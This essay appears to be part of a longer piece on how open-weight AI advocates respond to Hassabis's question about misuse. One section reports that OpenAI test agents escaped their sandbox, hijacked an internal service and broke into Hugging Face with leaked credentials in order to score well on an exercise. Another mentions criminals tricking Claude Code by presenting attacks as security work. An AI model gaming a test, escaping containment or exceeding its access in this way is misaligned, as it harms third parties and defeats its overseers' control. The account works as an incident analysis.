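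No outlet appears to have reported a launch by early December 2026. By then Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

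Without government backing, the new authority could not make its tests a condition of access to the American market. That condition was the only part of Hassabis's plan that put pressure on foreign developers of open models.

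## How open-source advocates answer his question

No prominent advocate of open release appears to have replied to the interview itself, so the answers here come from the wider debate about open weights. Some advocates explain how people could limit misuse, while others think Hassabis asked the wrong question.

### What a release adds

The most carefully developed answer, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), happened to come out a day before the interview. It argued for judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models, web search and other tools people already have. By this standard, releasing a model that explains something about a virus adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. The paper's many co-authors included people from Meta and from Hugging Face, which hosts open models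 for download.

They proposed six steps for assessing any particular misuse, and worked through two examples.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
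| Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, and companies pay people who report flaws | Websites can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Users have made vast numbers of images, and can fine-tune a model on one person |
| Ease of new defences | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | The models run on a laptop, so containing them is hopeless, but hosts can remove versions made for this purpose |
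| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools, and better models don't upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They wrote that those studies might still be right but did not by themselves show that open models had made society less safe.

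This is a good way to argue about a release because people have to say which misuse they mean and what they are comparing it with. But an incomplete study doesn't show that a release is safe either, so a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, puts it on the developer, who should open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Hassabis's wording implied much the same.

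The marginal risk can also grow as models improve. The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumptions in the last row of the table, and by July 2026 OpenAI's models were finding and exploiting unknown flaws on their own. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change with the models' abilities. They also said their method could not weigh a release's benefits against its risks or account for unforeseen dangers.

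Companies with closed models use the same reasoning when it serves their interests. In June 2026 the American government put export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the order disproportionate, partly because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability in question.

### Whether secrecy only handicaps one's own side

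Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, addressed the worry about hostile states in an open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage and could easily steal models that fit on a thumb drive. In his view, closing the models would leave the best ones with a few large companies and the foreign governments that stole them, while start-ups and universities went without. RAND's finding that nobody can yet protect weights against the most capable states gives this argument some support.

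The theft argument works best against the idea that closed weights would keep a great power from getting frontier AI, but Hassabis had asked about individuals as well as states. A spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would expose the theft and help the agency's rivals. An open release gives the model to every government, gang and lone attacker who can run it, including those who could never have broken into Google. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, was concerned with the spread of open models among malicious non-state groups, and thought policy had not kept pace.

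On smaller attackers, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have far more computing power. This is one of the few direct answers to Hassabis's question. His argument is plausible for hacking, where a well-funded defender can search its own software for flaws before an attacker does, but less convincing where the attacker needs only one success and computing power doesn't help much with the defence.

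Zuckerberg told Patel in an April 2024 interview, less than two months after Hassabis's, that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. His position at that point was close to Hassabis's. Both favoured openness up to some level of danger, and neither said exactly where that level was.

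Since 2024 advocates have had a version of the argument that doesn't depend on spies. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that come close to the American frontier, so an attacker can download those whatever American companies do. Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, gave the advocates' slogan in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The argument is a serious objection to restricting only American models. Advocates who make it also concede that bad actors will have the models, and they leave it to defenders to stop them.

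### The break-in at Hugging Face

Advocates found their best example of open weights helping a defender in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a very capable internal research model on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents and could run programs and take many steps by themselves. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had put the models in a sandbox with restricted internet access. They could fetch software only through an internal service called Artifactory.

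Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May, and by late June some had taken control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

From 8 July the agents used another unknown flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their exercises. One agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but they were trying to do well on the test.

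Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring, then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the material to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

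Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day.

The case shows that open weights can help a defender when closed models don't. It also weakens the assumption that a developer always knows what its closed models are doing, although OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour.

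The episode doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers. The closed models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. GLM-5.2 can't distinguish them either, so if it analyses attack code for Hugging Face, it will presumably do the same for a criminal. Closed developers could fix part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses less, though a small organisation might not be vetted in time and would still have to send its secrets to another company. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

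### Misuse of closed models

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has argued that people can misuse any advanced model and that such risks "are not unique to open systems", as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. In November 2024, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that deepfakes and fake news were easier to make with closed models, which are more convenient to use, according to a post by fdaudens (2024).

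There is good evidence that criminals and states misuse closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a spying campaign by what it said was a Chinese state group, which used the same tool against about thirty targets and got into a few. The hackers tricked the model by presenting the task as legitimate security work. Closed developers have safeguards that open ones lack, but in both cases these failed for a while.

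The best-known state case involving an open model is ChatBIT. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted Meta's Llama into this tool, which was meant for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions, according to AIM Research's *Open Source AI Is Giving Rise To National Security Nightmares*, which drew on a Reuters report. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta could do little to enforce them. An older Llama model probably gave the Chinese military little it couldn't have built itself. Kapoor and colleagues, however, had found open models to be the bigger problem for fake sexual images, which goes against Wolf's claim about deepfakes.

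The small number of known cases doesn't show whether criminals use open models rarely or often, because no developer sees what a gang does with an open model in private. Anthropic could discover the extortion and the spying because the model ran on its own servers. ChatBIT came to light because its makers had described it in academic papers, which criminals don't usually do. The Strategist, an Australian security publication, points out that people without technical skills can now set up an "uncensored" model in minutes, and that some websites offering such models advertise that they keep no logs.

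Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, accepted in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that closed models' safeguards are imperfect, but compared them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. Artzi added that a closed model has an owner whom victims can hold responsible, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI.

### Concentrated power

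Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks Hassabis's side worries about the wrong danger. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI", he told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, reported that Delangue meant unequal access to AI among countries and companies, and between those who attack computer systems and those who defend them.

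One can share much of this concern without accepting his conclusion. If most people depend on three or four companies for AI, those companies decide what it will and won't do, and can raise prices or cut people off. When many businesses build on the same model, a single flaw may affect all of them. Kapoor and colleagues likewise considered it a benefit of open models that more people get to decide what behaviour is acceptable. But this is a trade-off between risks. Someone might reasonably accept more crime in exchange for less concentrated power, but would still need to tell Hassabis how much more crime to expect and what anyone would do about it.

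Delangue proposes regulating apps and the online services that run models, where there is a company to hold responsible, and leaving the model weights alone. In The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, he compares weights to steel, the online services to engine suppliers, and finished apps to cars. Governments crash-test cars but don't ask a steel mill to guarantee that nobody will make a weapon from its steel. Under his proposal, an AI hiring tool, for example, would have to obey employment law whatever model it used.

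This suits the hiring tool but not the people Hassabis asked about, because a terrorist who downloads a model doesn't use a regulated service or sell an app. The comparison with steel also makes a model sound less finished than it is. Steel needs a factory to become a car, but a downloaded model can answer questions the same day. As The Next Web noted, Hugging Face makes money by hosting the layer that Delangue wants left unregulated, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

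### The open letter of July 2026

Many of these arguments appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that asked American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Webull reported that Hassabis also endorsed the effort on X, writing that "a strong and secure open ecosystem" was important and that responsible standards should apply to both open and closed models.

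The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models. It adds that outsiders can find and fix problems in open models that they would never see in closed ones. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, considered its only surprising point.

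The signatories are more cautious in practice than in the letter. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry rallies around open models* observed that most big developers keep the weights of their best models private. Some also have a commercial interest in openness. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips if more people run their own models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in a statement that said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every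 sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei disagreed with the letter most sharply about defence. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and gave biology as his example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. People can find and repair a software flaw within days, so we can learn little about pandemics from a success like Hugging Face's. Amodei sensibly wanted testing to settle the question, but tests of a model can measure how much it helps an attacker far better than how fast a society would respond.

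Alexander found Anthropic's statement ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and the statement didn't specify what should happen then. He preferred to wait, arguing that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one, and that AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. He admitted that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban passed after the first attack would also stop only new releases, leaving everyone with the copies they already had.

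### Answers and rejections

Hassabis had asked how to stop bad actors from using open models. Zuckerberg's point about computing power and the letter's point about defence both address this. On both views, bad actors will get the models, and defenders with equally good or better ones will limit the harm. Delangue's plan to regulate apps and services also addresses the question, but only for misuse that passes through a company.

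In the other arguments, advocates reject a premise of the question. Those who cite marginal risk dispute that an open release gives bad actors much they didn't already have. Those who point to spies and to closed models' failures deny that keeping weights private would stop bad actors, and those who warn about concentrated power deny that stopping them should come first. An advocate can consistently hold all of these views and still have no way to stop someone who has downloaded a dangerous model. Amodei's compulsory tests and Hassabis's own proposal for a standards body are both meant to keep such a model from being published.
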